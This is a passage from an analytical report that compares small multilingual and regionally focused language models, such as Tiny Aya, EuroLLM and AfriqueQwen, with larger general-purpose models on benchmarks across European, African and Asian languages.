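| Gemma 3 12B | 74.5 | 70.3 | 54.9 | 87.9 | 87.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 75.8 | 61.6 | 90.8 | 89.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.5 | 79.9 | 71.3 | 93.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7 | 79.9 | 68.0 | 91.1 | 93.0 |

EuroLLM 22B, a multilingual-focused model, trails Llama, a larger general-purpose model, by 7 to 21 points. It also trails Gemma 3 12B, a general-purpose model with about half its parameters, on every test.

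EuroLLM 22B beats Apertus 70B on four of the five tests, with under a third of the parameters and about a quarter of Apertus's 15 trillion training tokens. Since both models focus on multilingual training, comparing them reveals little about the effect of that focus. Much of EuroLLM's lead also comes from newer instruction tuning, which included two million science and mathematics examples. Before instruction tuning, Apertus is the stronger model. An earlier version of EuroLLM 22B, built on a similar base model, scored 61.2 on MMLU and 73.9 on MGSM, almost the same as Apertus.

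Comparing the two EuroLLM sizes gives a rough estimate of how much of Llama's lead comes from its larger size. Going from 9 to 22 billion parameters raised the MMLU score by 4.1 points. If each further doubling helped equally, going to 70 billion would add about 5 more, roughly a third of the 14.3-point gap to Llama. By the same calculation, size would explain about half of the gap on MMLU-ProX and MGSM. On all three benchmarks, the rest must come from differences in training. The estimates for size may be too high, because the 22-billion-parameter model was also trained on better-filtered text than the smaller one.

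The gap to Llama is also about as wide in English as in the EU languages, which suggests that language has little to do with it. The next table compares each model's MMLU score in English with its average in the EU languages:

| Model | English | EU languages | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM 9B | 65.5 | 61.5 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.3 | 54.3 | 14.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 69.3 | 49.3 | 20.0 |
| EuroLLM 22B | 69.8 | 65.6 | 4.2 |
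| OLMo 3.1 32B | 80.1 | 68.2 | 11.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 80.4 | 75.8 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 84.0 | 79.9 | 4.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.6 | 79.9 | 4.7 |

Among the small models, a focus on multilingual training clearly helps. EuroLLM 9B is slightly behind Llama 3.1 8B in English but seven points ahead in the EU languages. However, Llama 3.3 70B loses barely more outside English than EuroLLM does, so a multilingually focused model has almost no language gap to exploit. The two Llama models are from different releases, and newer tuning may have helped the larger one. The two OLMo models, whose American developers put English first, show the same pattern less strongly.

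This might not hold for languages with less text. All 24 EU languages are written in the Latin, Greek or Cyrillic alphabet, and most have plenty of web pages.

### Storing facts and learning methods

A model cannot work out a small town's population from other facts, so it has to use some of its parameters to store the number. Choosing the right training languages doesn't reduce the storage needed. This fits the earlier finding that newer open models recall no more obscure facts than older ones of the same size. Developers can still choose which facts a model sees most often, as Gamayun's makers did for Russian culture, though the model's lead on their quiz was small.

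A model that stored each fact once for all languages would save a lot of space. It would only need to connect each language's words to the shared fact, but the BLEnD results suggest that small models often fail to make this connection.

Mathematics is different because one method solves many problems and is the same in every language, so a model can learn it from English text and apply it in other languages. OLMo 3 7B scored 80.6% on MGSM, an arithmetic test, in the EU languages, while EuroLLM 22B, which has about three times as many parameters, scored 77.8%. OLMo did better at arithmetic even though it was much worse at judging ordinary text in these languages, scoring 30.0% on HellaSwag against EuroLLM's 62.6%.

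*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of Greek, describes one proposed mechanism, in which multilingual models do much of their internal processing in a form close to English. If so, a model can apply what it learned from English mathematics to any language it can convert into that form.

In *Building Multilingual Bridges*, Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues (2026) tuned Tiny Aya on a fixed set of multilingual examples and increasing amounts of English reasoning data. Averaged over English and 44 other languages, mathematics scores kept rising with more English data. Scores for open-ended writing and following instructions hardly changed, and for those tasks a tenth of the English data worked as well as all of it. English examples can therefore improve a model's arithmetic in Turkish somewhat, but developers should not expect them to improve its Turkish prose.

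Size also matters for reasoning. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) tested how often models could already give the right answer when their written reasoning was cut off early. On school arithmetic, 32-billion-parameter models were generally better at this than 7-billion-parameter models in all 11 languages. But the gap between Swahili and English remained at the larger size, and on competition problems the ability almost disappeared at both sizes.

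### Goldfish: better prediction, worse reasoning

If fluency and reasoning depend on different things, a model could be good at one and poor at the other. Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2024), in *Goldfish*, built models that come close to this. They trained separate models for each of 350 languages, with at most 125 million parameters and one gigabyte of text, and compared these with four multilingual models of 4.5 to 10 billion parameters, including XGLM and BLOOM. Each model predicted the second half of a sentence from the first half and was scored with a measure of loss that did not depend on its vocabulary.

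The Goldfish models had lower loss than all four rivals in 98 of 204 languages. Their loss was on average 13% lower than that of the 4.5-billion-parameter XGLM across 100 languages. Nearly all of that advantage came from languages with little text. The Goldfish models' loss was 2% lower in languages with a full gigabyte of text available and 29% lower in those with a tenth as much.

That version of XGLM was sometimes a very weak baseline. In 24 of 102 languages, it predicted text worse than a bigram model, which predicts each token only from the one before it. The larger XGLM covers only 30 languages, most of them with plenty of text, and beat Goldfish in 28 of the 30.

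On tests of reading and common sense outside English, the order changed:

| Test | Guessing | Goldfish, up to 125M | XGLM 7.5B | BLOOM 7.1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 25.0% | 28.2% | 30.6% | 30.2% |
| Cause and effect | 50.0% | 54.9% | 60.6% | 56.9% |
| Story endings | 50.0% | 52.5% | 59.9% | 58.2% |

XGLM 7.5B was worse than Goldfish at predicting text in 82 languages of the reading test, but it still answered more questions correctly in 56 of them. It had apparently learned something from other languages that helped on the test.

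This is good evidence that better fluency doesn't always bring better reasoning, but all the scores are close to chance, so they are little guide to how the models handle difficult reasoning. Chang and colleagues argue that 125 million parameters are more than enough for a gigabyte of text, and they attribute the difference to multilingual training. But the models they compared with Goldfish had both more parameters and more training text, and the comparison can't fully separate the effects of the two. Training a model of Goldfish's size on many languages and giving it the same tests would help separate them.

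### Thinking for longer

A small model can also make up for its size by reasoning longer about each question. Yong, Adilazuarda and colleagues (2025) tested this outside English in *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling*, using s1, a set of Qwen2.5 models that other researchers had tuned on just 1,000 English science and mathematics problems with long worked solutions. Raising the limit on reasoning from 500 tokens to 8,000 improved the 14-billion-parameter model's MGSM score outside English by 9.4 points, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model's by only 1.8. Longer reasoning helped consistently only in models with about 3 billion parameters or more, so the method may do little for a model as small as Gamayun or MORENA.

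With this extra thinking, the 14-billion-parameter s1 averaged 81.0% across the test's 11 languages, including English. Gemma 3 27B, which has nearly twice as many parameters, averaged 79.8%. The smaller model therefore matched the larger one across languages, but through English reasoning practice. Gemma had the broader language training and led 78.0% to 57.2% in Swahili and 76.0% to 58.0% in Telugu. In the other nine languages, s1 averaged 86.2% and Gemma 80.4%.

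The s1 model has fewer parameters than Gemma but used more computation per answer, because it wrote an average of 2,352 tokens per problem, compared with Gemma's 462. At two operations per parameter for each token, s1 did about 2.6 times as much arithmetic. It needs less memory, which matters on a small device, but users wait longer for an answer.

Longer thinking helped far less with other subjects. On a translated MMLU, it raised scores by 11.5 points in science and mathematics and by 3.2 in business. In medicine, scores rose slightly, then fell to two points below where they started. On English questions about food customs around the world, more thinking made the answers worse. These results roughly fit the idea that thinking helps a model apply a method but can't supply a fact it never stored.

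These models normally reason in English, whatever the language of the question. When Yong and colleagues forced the 14-billion-parameter s1 to reason in the user's language, its accuracy fell from 90.3% to 89.0% in high-resource languages and from 73.9% to 65.4% in Bengali, Swahili, Telugu and Thai. Reasoning in Swahili also took about 3.5 times as much computation as reasoning in French, probably because the tokeniser splits Swahili words into more pieces.

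Part of the problem may be that models make poor use of reasoning written in these languages. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) tested this by supplying reasoning that a model had written in Swahili or Telugu for questions in other languages. Accuracy was usually higher when the reasoning was first translated into English, even though its content was the same.

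Training can reduce the loss, as Dobler and colleagues found with reinforcement learning. *Native Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Low-Resource Southeast Asian Languages* (2026) reports that further training raised scores on competition mathematics two- to threefold when models had to reason in the target language. When they could reason in any language, two of the three models scored slightly lower than before the training.

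Harder problems can also make a model stop answering in the user's language. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that the thinking version of OLMo 3 7B answered 77.6% of easy Chinese mathematics problems in Chinese, but only 13.9% of those one level harder. Someone choosing a model for Chinese schoolchildren would not see this from an accuracy score alone.

### Understanding the question

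When Yong and colleagues tested s1, the language of the question affected its accuracy more than the language of its reasoning. The model got 84.0% right when it was given questions in English and made to reason in Swahili, but 59.6% when the questions were in Swahili and the reasoning was in English.

Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, divided a model's work into understanding the question, reasoning about it, and writing the answer. To remove mistakes in understanding, they began the model's reasoning with a correct English translation of the question. To remove mistakes in writing, they took the answer from the reasoning instead of the final reply.

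The first change had a large effect, while the second made almost no difference. On easy mathematics problems, Qwen3 4B's accuracy rose from 29.3% to 88.0% in Swahili and from 69.9% to 87.7% in Telugu. On competition-level problems, its Swahili score rose from 28.8% to 50.4%, close to the 53.9% it got in English without help. The translation removed most of the language gap, leaving the difficulty of the mathematics as the main obstacle. Across ten languages and five models, relative accuracy on the easy problems had a correlation of 0.95 with the quality of the model's own translations into English.

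These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the English translations were the dataset's own reference versions. Kang and colleagues also trained a detector to identify when the model had misunderstood a question, and supplied a translation only in those cases. Average accuracy on the easy problems rose from 81.1% to 88.0% with about a fifth of them translated, compared with 89.4% when all were translated.

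Language focus therefore helps with reasoning, but only to a limited extent. It can help a model interpret a Swahili problem correctly, and misinterpretation causes most of the errors. A general-purpose model can get much the same help from a translation system, as the small GPT-3 did when it beat XGLM on story endings. Once both models interpret the question correctly, the one with better mathematical training has the advantage.

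### Tiny Aya with a thinking mode

In September 2026, Mofakhami and colleagues added a thinking mode to Tiny Aya, which had lacked one. They trained one version to reason in English and another to reason in the user's language. They trained the second on a large collection of English reasoning, partly written by a much bigger model, and on translated reasoning in 44 languages, with fewer than 5,000 examples for most languages. They also mixed in multilingual requests and answers without reasoning.

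In a smaller experiment, the team tested arithmetic in languages for which the model had seen no reasoning examples. Making those ordinary examples a tenth of the mixture raised accuracy from 49% to 67%. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding, since the ordinary examples could teach the model to understand those languages better but not to do arithmetic.

On GlobalMGSM, the version that thinks in English scored 70.8% outside English, compared with 52.8% for the original Tiny Aya. Qwen3.5 4B scored 52.2% with its thinking mode on, lower than the 62.5% it scored with thinking off in Salamanca and colleagues' test. The earlier average includes English, but that explains at most about one point of the gap. Differences in prompts and settings may explain more. Qwen3.5 is also prone to repeating itself until it runs out of tokens, at least when forced to think in the user's language. So switching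 off its thinking mode did not necessarily put it at a disadvantage in arithmetic.

Harder tests give a different picture. The table shows averages outside English, and includes Magistral Small, a reasoning model from the French company Mistral with seven times as many parameters as Tiny Aya:

| Test | Tiny Aya, thinking in English | Tiny Aya, thinking in the user's language | Qwen3.5 4B, thinking on | Magistral Small 24B |
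|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced mathematics (PolyMath) | 18.6 | 11.1 | 39.8 | 15.9 |
| Everyday common sense (Global PIQA) | 72.3 | 70.7 | 78.6 | 77.1 |
| Local culture (Macaron) | 42.6 | 39.8 | 37.0 | 49.6 |
| Following instructions | 52.8 | 50.7 | 23.8 | 50.9 |
| Open-ended writing | 85.3 | 85.8 | 79.9 | 80.8 |

Tiny Aya performs almost as well when it thinks in the user's language, except in advanced mathematics, where Qwen3.5 scores more than twice as high as either version of Tiny Aya. Mofakhami and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a reinforcement learning stage in Tiny Aya's training. A developer could add that stage without adding parameters, but it might weaken other skills. M-Thinker, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics in five languages, scored 32.6 on PolyMath but only 30.0 on open-ended writing.

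Tiny Aya does better than Magistral at open-ended writing and about as well at following instructions. Magistral leads by about five to ten points on everyday common sense and local culture, even though it officially supports only 24 languages and the common-sense test covers more than twice as many.

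## Languages with little text online

Tiny Aya trails its closest competitors at school arithmetic overall, but the order reverses in African languages. Salamanca and colleagues looked at the results by region because native speakers had checked the translated questions, so the questions should mean the same thing in every language:

| Model | African languages | All 35 languages |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny Aya, 3.35B | 39.2% | 52.8% |
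| Qwen3.5 4B | 20.9% | 62.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17.6% | 55.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 6.25% | 60.9% |

The arithmetic is the same in every language, so drops this large mostly reflect trouble with the language. Qwen3 4B can do the arithmetic, since its accuracy on easy Swahili problems tripled when Kang and colleagues gave it an English translation. Without a translation, it may not produce a usable answer, even though Alibaba lists Swahili among the model's supported languages. In Salamanca and colleagues' safety test, 91% of its answers to harmful requests in Swahili were invalid. Tiny Aya responded safely to 94% of the same requests, though the judge was Command A, one of Tiny Aya's teacher models.

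The pattern is similar for everyday requests. On mDolly, the other models' scores fell steeply as the number of web pages in a language decreased, while Tiny Aya's fell much less.

Still, 39.2% is a low score. Tiny Aya's lead may not last, because Qwen3.5 came out a few weeks later and scored more than three times as high as its own predecessor in African languages. These models also differ in much more than their African-language training text, so a better test is to add such text to a single model.

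### Who gains most from African text

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AfriqueLLM*, ran that test on models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They continued each model's pretraining on about 25 billion tokens, most of them in 20 African languages. No language got much more than a billion tokens, and the team repeated text in languages that had less of it to bring them closer to that limit. They also added English, French, Portuguese and Arabic to preserve the models' existing skills, along with code, mathematics and some machine-translated text.

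They then used seven tests from AfroBench, a collection of benchmarks for 64 African languages. The table shows average scores before the extra training and the change after it, with the amount of text the team had collected in each language:

| Language | Text available (million tokens) | Gemma 3 12B before | Change | Qwen3 14B before | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 2,920 | 66.8 | −0.5 | 58.7 | +14.3 |
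| Amharic | 989 | 59.9 | +0.9 | 42.0 | +22.7 |
| Hausa | 500 | 57.8 | +2.6 | 32.2 | +34.0 |
| Kinyarwanda | 481 | 52.7 | +3.4 | 31.0 | +30.0 |
| Zulu | 350 | 53.7 | +3.8 | 35.1 | +26.4 |
| Igbo | 318 | 52.8 | +3.0 | 32.9 | +28.1 |
| Xhosa | 268 | 53.2 | +4.8 | 36.7 | +25.1 |
| Shona | 263 | 56.7 | +3.0 | 33.3 | +31.2 |
| Yoruba | 258 | 43.6 | +11.0 | 33.7 | +27.5 |
| Southern Sotho | 203 | 51.1 | +7.0 | 35.8 | +26.6 |
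| Oromo | 93 | 41.4 | +13.1 | 35.4 | +26.7 |

For Gemma, the gain clearly grows as text gets scarcer, with a rank correlation of about −0.88 between the gain and the amount of text. Qwen3 shows no such trend once Swahili is left out. The likely reason is that Gemma already had some ability in most of these languages and was weakest in those with the least text, while Qwen3 had little ability in any of them except Swahili. The gain depends on how much text in the language the general-purpose model was already trained on, and scarcity is only a rough guide to that amount.

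This agrees with the earlier result, derived from the ATLAS formula, that a small model can outperform a large one only while the large one has too little training text.

The gains also did not extend to languages missing from the training text. In a later experiment, the team extended the training of Qwen3.5 4B from 20 African languages to 50. They could test five of the new ones (Ewe, Lingala, Luganda, Twi and Wolof). Training on the first 20 languages had left the average for these five at about 32, and including them in the training text raised it to 48.6. The average for the original 20 stayed at 58.3, so adding 30 languages did no visible harm, and the curse of multilinguality was not a reason to exclude any language at this scale.

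### What the extra text is worth in parameters

Yu and colleagues tested Gemma 3 at three sizes, which allows a rough comparison between adding text and increasing model size. The original models averaged 40.3 over the seven tests with 4 billion parameters, 54.8 with 12 billion and 60.7 with 27 billion. Further training on African-language text raised the smallest to 47.9 and the middle one to 58.8. If scores rise evenly with each doubling of size between these points, each gain is about what a model 1.75 times larger would give. Neither adapted model matched the original model at the next size up.

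Qwen3 gives a very different answer. The adapted 4-billion-parameter model scored 54.9, nearly 15 points higher than the unadapted 14-billion-parameter one and level with Gemma 3 12B. The adapted 14-billion-parameter model, AfriqueQwen 14B, then beat Gemma 3 27B on average:

| Test | Qwen3 14B | AfriqueQwen 14B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 16.6 | 45.0 | 35.4 |
| Translation | 23.8 | 63.8 | 48.4 |
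| Whether one sentence follows from another | 43.2 | 49.0 | 46.9 |
| Reading comprehension | 50.7 | 74.6 | 74.8 |
| School and professional knowledge | 39.7 | 52.2 | 55.5 |
| Identifying what a user wants | 41.8 | 77.8 | 79.7 |
| Sorting texts by topic | 66.3 | 82.6 | 84.3 |
| Average | 40.3 | 63.6 | 60.7 |

Age doesn't explain Gemma's lead, since Google and Alibaba released the two base models about a month apart in 2025. But most of the lead comes from translation and arithmetic, and across the other five tests Gemma is ahead by only about a point. The larger model also still does better on knowledge, as in the comparisons of European models.

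Qwen3 itself accounts for much of the arithmetic result. Yu and colleagues concluded that a base model's general ability was a better starting point than its familiarity with the target languages, and the smaller models' results support this. Gemma 3 4B started almost nine points ahead of Qwen3 4B and finished seven points behind it. Alibaba had trained Qwen3 on nine times as many tokens as Google used for Gemma 3 4B. So the best result for a focused African model came from adding a small amount of African text to an unusually heavily trained general-purpose model. This approach works well, but "focused beats general" is a slightly misleading description of it.

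The advantage also shrinks as general-purpose models improve. Before any training on African languages, Qwen3.5 4B scored 46.0, compared with 31.5 for Qwen3 4B, from the previous generation. The same African-language training raised the older model's score by 23.4 points and the newer one's by 11.1, less than half as much.

Adaptation lowered the average score across English and French by 10.2% for Llama 3.1 8B, but by only 1.6% for Qwen3 8B. None of the adapted models had instruction tuning, so they are not yet assistants. Yu and colleagues describe the shortage of good instruction data in African languages as a remaining bottleneck.

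### Text alone does not teach arithmetic

The African text alone would not have produced the arithmetic gains. When Yu and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B further on only ordinary web text, its arithmetic score fell from 24.1 to 23.8 and its knowledge score from 48.2 to 46.7, while its translation score rose by 13 points. When the mixture also included code, mathematics and translated text, the arithmetic score rose to 30.9.

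*The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) reports similarly disappointing results with Gemma 3 4B. Continued pretraining on African languages raised the model's arithmetic score from 2.9% to 4.7% without worked examples, and from roughly 6% to 10% with eight. An extra training objective added less than a percentage point.

These papers all use versions of the same African arithmetic questions, yet Gemma 3 4B scores 2.9% in one, 10.2% in another and 17.6% in Salamanca and colleagues' report, which used the instruction-tuned model and asked it to work step by step. Comparing Tiny Aya's 39.2% with AfriqueQwen's 45.0% therefore doesn't show which model is better.

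### MORENA

*South Africa's Vambo Ai Launches Model for African Languages* (allAfrica, 2026) describes MORENA, the model that introduced this report's subject, as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download it. It was trained from scratch on English, French and 12 African languages. The fullest figures are in a Taiwanese news report, *非洲本土AI模型MORENA問世 擊敗科技巨頭展現成本效益* (葉, 2026). On a benchmark measuring loss in bits per byte, where lower is better, MORENA scored 1.408, the best of 26 models. A 12-billion-parameter Gemma did worse on the same text.

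Gemma also needs about 11 times as much computation. Its size accounts for a factor of eight, and the rest comes from its vocabulary, which splits text in African languages into 1.39 times as many tokens.

By the strictest definition of a match, equal loss on the same text, this result is a clear win for a small focused model over a much larger general-purpose one. But lower loss is weak evidence of better performance on tasks. The Goldfish models had lower loss than far larger models in about a hundred languages, yet did worse on tests of reading and common sense. A model trained mainly on African text could easily predict Yoruba sentences better than Gemma and still answer fewer Yoruba questions correctly. AfroBench scores for MORENA and Gemma 3 12B, measured in the same way, would settle how the two compare on tasks.

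The MORENA paper also compares its model with Lugha-Llama 8B, a version of Llama 3.1 that another group had adapted to African languages. MORENA did better in 8 of 12 languages, and its instruction-tuned version led in all five languages that both models cover. In April 2025, *Lugha-Llama* (2025) reported the best overall score of any open-weight model on IrokoBench, a set of reasoning and knowledge tests in African languages. But general-purpose models soon overtook Lugha-Llama, so beating it no longer shows that a model beats the best open models. On Yu and colleagues' seven tests, Lugha-Llama averages 45.9, well above the original Llama's 35.3 but about nine points below Gemma 3 12B.

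MORENA cost only about $40,000, for about 22,000 chip-hours. If the chips ran at 40% of their top speed, that is enough to train a model of this size on roughly a trillion tokens. Its African languages have far less text than that, so either the budget covered more than one training run or most of the tokens were English, French, repeated or synthetic.

### Other small models, and the closed ones

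Two smaller projects make similar claims about narrower tasks. One is MzansiLM, a 125-million-parameter model for South African languages. *MzansiText and MzansiLM* reports that the model competed with models more than ten times larger after it was fine-tuned to turn structured data into isiXhosa sentences. With only a few worked examples in the prompt, it scored close to chance on reasoning tasks, as did much larger models.

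Crane AI Labs tuned a 1-billion-parameter Gemma for Swahili. Google DeepMind's *Swahili Gemma 1B from Crane AI Labs bridges the gap*, a promotional page, reports that it reaches 94% of the performance of Gemma 3 27B on two measures of overlap with reference translations. That figure makes the two models seem closer than they are. In Meta's translation tests, the smallest OMT-LLaMA got 93% of the score of the version eight times its size when translating into high-resource languages, even though the two are not equally good.

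Closed models, available only through their makers' services, have been harder to match. *Lugha-Llama* describes earlier adapted models as far behind GPT-4 on African-language questions that need expert knowledge. Yu and colleagues write that open models trail closed ones most in African languages, and they used GPT-4.1 to translate their training text because it did well on AfroBench. A developer who relies on a closed model to produce Igbo training text has weak grounds for claiming that small models have overtaken it.

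### South and South-East Asia

The African results may not carry over to Asia, where several regional groups have built models in the same way. SEA-LION, from Singapore, is a family of models with 8 and 9 billion parameters for 11 South-East Asian languages. Its developers continued pretraining Llama and Gemma models on 200 billion tokens of English, code and regional text, about eight times what Yu and colleagues used. Salamanca and colleagues say it has the best results on South-East Asian benchmarks. They don't say how large the competing models were, so this supports regional training but doesn't show how far it can make up for a model's smaller size.

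Tiny Aya's results suggest that the opportunity is smaller in much of Asia. Even using the best Tiny Aya version for each region, its developers claim an advance over models of similar size only for African and West Asian languages. Gemma 3 4B beat Tiny Aya on everyday requests in Hindi and Tamil, and EKA-1 came only fourth of eight on Indian-language tests. Developers of general-purpose models have had plenty of Hindi, Thai and Indonesian text to train on. Khmer and Lao would be better places to look for gains like those in African languages.

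### When there is almost no text

Even if focused models have an advantage where text is scarce, that advantage may not be largest in the rarest languages, because at some point there is too little text to train even a focused model.

Data Science for Social Impact, the University of Pretoria group behind AfirkaLLM, gathered what may be one of the largest open collections of African text, with 18.6 billion tokens in 256 languages. Afrikaans and Swahili make up about half of it, while 173 of the languages have fewer than a million tokens each. By comparison, Setswana, the language with the least text in Yu and colleagues' first experiment, had 92 million tokens.

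Repeating the training text helped Yu and colleagues, who turned Setswana's 92 million tokens into 368 million and did much the same for Oromo. The adapted Qwen3 14B scored 62.0 in Oromo, close to its 61.5 in Zulu. But repeating a million tokens four times gives only four million, which is too little to learn a language from. Meta's translation results are consistent with this. OMT-LLaMA 8B beat the far larger Llama 3 70B in every group of languages except the one with no parallel text. Focusing on particular languages seems to help most when they have perhaps a hundred million to a billion tokens, an amount that general-purpose developers could easily overlook but a specialist can still use.

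Some of the text that seems to be missing is online but labelled as the wrong language. Automatic tools sort web pages by language, so a developer collecting Hausa text misses any Hausa page labelled as Arabic. GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, says that leading tools often label African text as English or French. Its own tool, built with the French company Pleias, identifies the language correctly 83% of the time on a test of real web text, more than ten percentage points better than the leading alternatives.

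People can also help crawlers find more text. The Pretoria group had 85 contributors in 19 countries suggest websites in 34 languages for Common Crawl to visit, and the next crawl collected 343,000 more African-language pages. Only 109,062 of the 892,000 pages the group shortlisted from that crawl passed its checks, which required two independent language detectors to agree.

Machine translation is the other way to produce text, but it is often poor for these languages. Yu and colleagues filtered an existing collection of a billion sentence pairs for quality and kept 4 million. Even these seemed to slightly harm the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, whose arithmetic score fell from 30.9 to 29.6 when they were added to the training mixture. GPT-4.1's translations were better, and the team recommends them. For the 4-billion-parameter model, though, adding them to a mixture that already had code and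 mathematics raised the arithmetic score only from 14.7 to 14.8 and slightly lowered the knowledge score. Translation improved by about a point. Differences this small could be noise, and the paper has no matching run for the larger model, so the evidence for using synthetic text in African languages is still weak.

### Local knowledge, and who checks the tests

Salamanca and colleagues found little sign that a model made for a region knows more about it. On BLEnD's questions about everyday life, at least one of the four Tiny Aya versions beat Gemma 3 4B in 8 of 16 countries and regions. If all five models were equally good, the best of the four would be expected to beat Gemma at least that often.

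The version tuned for South Asia produced the most gains over Gemma, including in Hausa and Sundanese. Neither is a South Asian language, and the version was tuned without any African data, so regional focus doesn't explain those gains. Its tuning data contained an unusually large share of English, and it also improved the most when the team asked the questions in English.

Asking in English generally gave better answers, and the advantage was especially large for Assam because Tiny Aya was not trained on Assamese. Speakers of a language with little text online may get a better answer about their local food by asking in English, which defeats much of the purpose of a local-language model.

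On NormAd, the questions about manners, accuracy also fell most for African countries when the team switched from English to a local language. But the team used machine translation to produce the local versions, so some of that drop may come from bad translations rather than missing knowledge. Asking the models to reason step by step raised average accuracy in both English and the local languages.

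Similar doubts apply to most tests in rare languages, because speakers of those languages have to write and check them. Yu and colleagues trained on 30 additional languages but had tests for only five, and the reading test covered only three. They couldn't show whether the training had worked for the other 25. The plot of Tiny Aya's quality against web pages also depends on Common Crawl's language labels, which are least reliable for the languages with the fewest pages.

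A written test may also not reflect how people would use the model. According to MBZUAI's *Why models can't answer if the question is about Africa*, many African languages are mainly spoken, and speakers who can read often learned to do so in English or French. Afri-MCQA, a set of cultural questions, therefore includes spoken versions. A text-only model like Tiny Aya couldn't answer the spoken questions.

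### Compression

Many speakers of these languages would need a model that runs on a phone without an internet connection. To do this, Tiny Aya must be compressed by storing each parameter less precisely, because the uncompressed model ran out of memory even on recent phones. The preferred compressed version produces about 32 tokens a second on an iPhone 17 Pro and 10 on an iPhone 13.

Salamanca and colleagues found that storing parameters at eight bits each barely reduced the quality of everyday answers. Two formats that use about four bits lowered scores by 1.4 and 2.1 points on average. The loss was larger for languages with fewer web pages, but levelled off among the rarest languages. Compression therefore slightly reduces Tiny Aya's advantage in the languages where it is largest, but a loss of a few points is small compared with its lead of more than 50 points over Gemma 3 4B in Zulu.

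## Comparison with the newest and largest general-purpose models

Gemma 3 4B, which Tiny Aya easily beats in Zulu, dates from March 2025. Google released its successor, Gemma 4, on April 1, 2026, according to Geo News' *Google launches Gemma 4 open models with 140 languages, 400M downloads*. That was less than three weeks after Salamanca and colleagues published their report on Tiny Aya. Most comparisons of small and large models become outdated this quickly, so a small model that matches last year's general-purpose model may not match this year's.

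### Longer lists of languages

Alibaba's Qwen family has added languages fastest. Qwen2.5 supported 29 languages. Alibaba lists 119 for Qwen3 and 201 languages and dialects for Qwen3.5, released in February 2026. The additions include Hawaiian, Fijian and more languages from the Niger-Congo family, which includes Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu. The vocabulary grew from 150,000 entries to 250,000, almost as many as Tiny Aya has. According to The Decoder's *Alibaba's free Qwen3.5*, the larger vocabulary should speed up processing by 10% to 60% in most languages.

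Gemma's language count has stayed at "over 140" since Gemma 3, but developers count languages in different ways. The *Models Overview* from FriendliAI, which hosts AI models, lists Gemma 4 as pretrained on more than 140 languages but supporting more than 35 "out of the box". Tiny Aya had instruction-style examples in all 70 of its languages, so it may still cover more than Gemma 4 by a standard roughly like the stricter "out of the box" count. Meta, by contrast, officially supports only eight languages in Llama 3.1 but trained the model on more, as *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) points out.

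Official support for a language does not guarantee that a model handles it well, as Qwen3 4B's poor results in Swahili showed. However, Qwen3.5, which supports more languages, was also much better at arithmetic in African languages.

### Later tests of Aya Expanse

Aya Expanse 32B's narrow win over Llama 3.1 70B is now two years old. Later studies have tested the Aya Expanse models on narrower tasks. One is *Marco-Bench-MIF* (2025), which measures how well models follow instructions in 30 languages. Aya Expanse officially covers 21 of the 30. The table averages the scores separately for covered and uncovered languages, leaving Chinese out of the first column because Llama's score for it is missing:

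| Model | 20 covered languages | Nine uncovered languages | All 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.6 | 30.2 | 37.9 |
| Aya 23 8B | 41.6 | 24.4 | 36.4 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 56.9 | 30.3 | 49.2 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 69.8 | 45.5 | 62.7 |

Aya Expanse 8B leads the Llama model of the same size by 15 points in the languages it covers and ties with it in the others. Language coverage alone doesn't explain this lead, because Aya 23, which came out earlier in 2024 with the same size and the same 23 languages, had no lead over Llama. The lead appeared only with Aya Expanse's newer base model and better tuning.

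The 15-point lead is slightly more than the 13 points Aya Expanse gains in those languages from having four times as many parameters. On this task, good multilingual training helped about as much as a fourfold increase in size, at least against a general-purpose model from 2024. In English, Llama led 71.4 to 65.1.

*Introducing OmniGEC* (2025) compares Aya Expanse 8B with the newer and larger Gemma 3 12B at correcting grammatical errors. When the models had to change the text as little as possible, Aya Expanse did better in every language except Estonian, Slovenian and Swedish, which it does not cover. In Estonian it scored more than 21 points lower. When the models could also rewrite sentences to sound more natural, Gemma did better on average, and Aya Expanse led only in Ukrainian, by almost two points. The researchers suspect that Aya Expanse needed fewer examples to learn the task.

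These results are encouraging for Aya Expanse, but the general-purpose models in the two studies have 8 and 12 billion parameters. Neither study repeats the open-ended comparison with a much larger model, so they don't show whether Aya Expanse 32B would still win against a large model from 2026.

### Size against release date

Comparing successive versions of one general-purpose family is a reasonable way to separate size from release date. Google DeepMind reports scores for Gemma 4 and Gemma 3 on MMMLU, a version of the MMLU exam that professional translators put into 14 languages:

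| Model | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27B | 70.7% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 2.3B | 67.4% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 4.5B | 76.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12B | 83.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 25.2B (3.8B active) | 86.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 30.7B | 88.4% |

A model one generation newer scored nearly 18 points higher at roughly the same size. That gain was larger than the one from a sevenfold increase in size within Gemma 4, where going from 4.5 to 30.7 billion parameters raised the score by about 12 points.

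A rate of progress follows from the same figures. If a newer model with $N_{\text{new}}$ parameters matches one with $N_{\text{old}}$ that came out $t$ months earlier, the size needed for a given score halves every

$$T = \frac{t}{\log_2(N_{\text{old}}/N_{\text{new}})}$$

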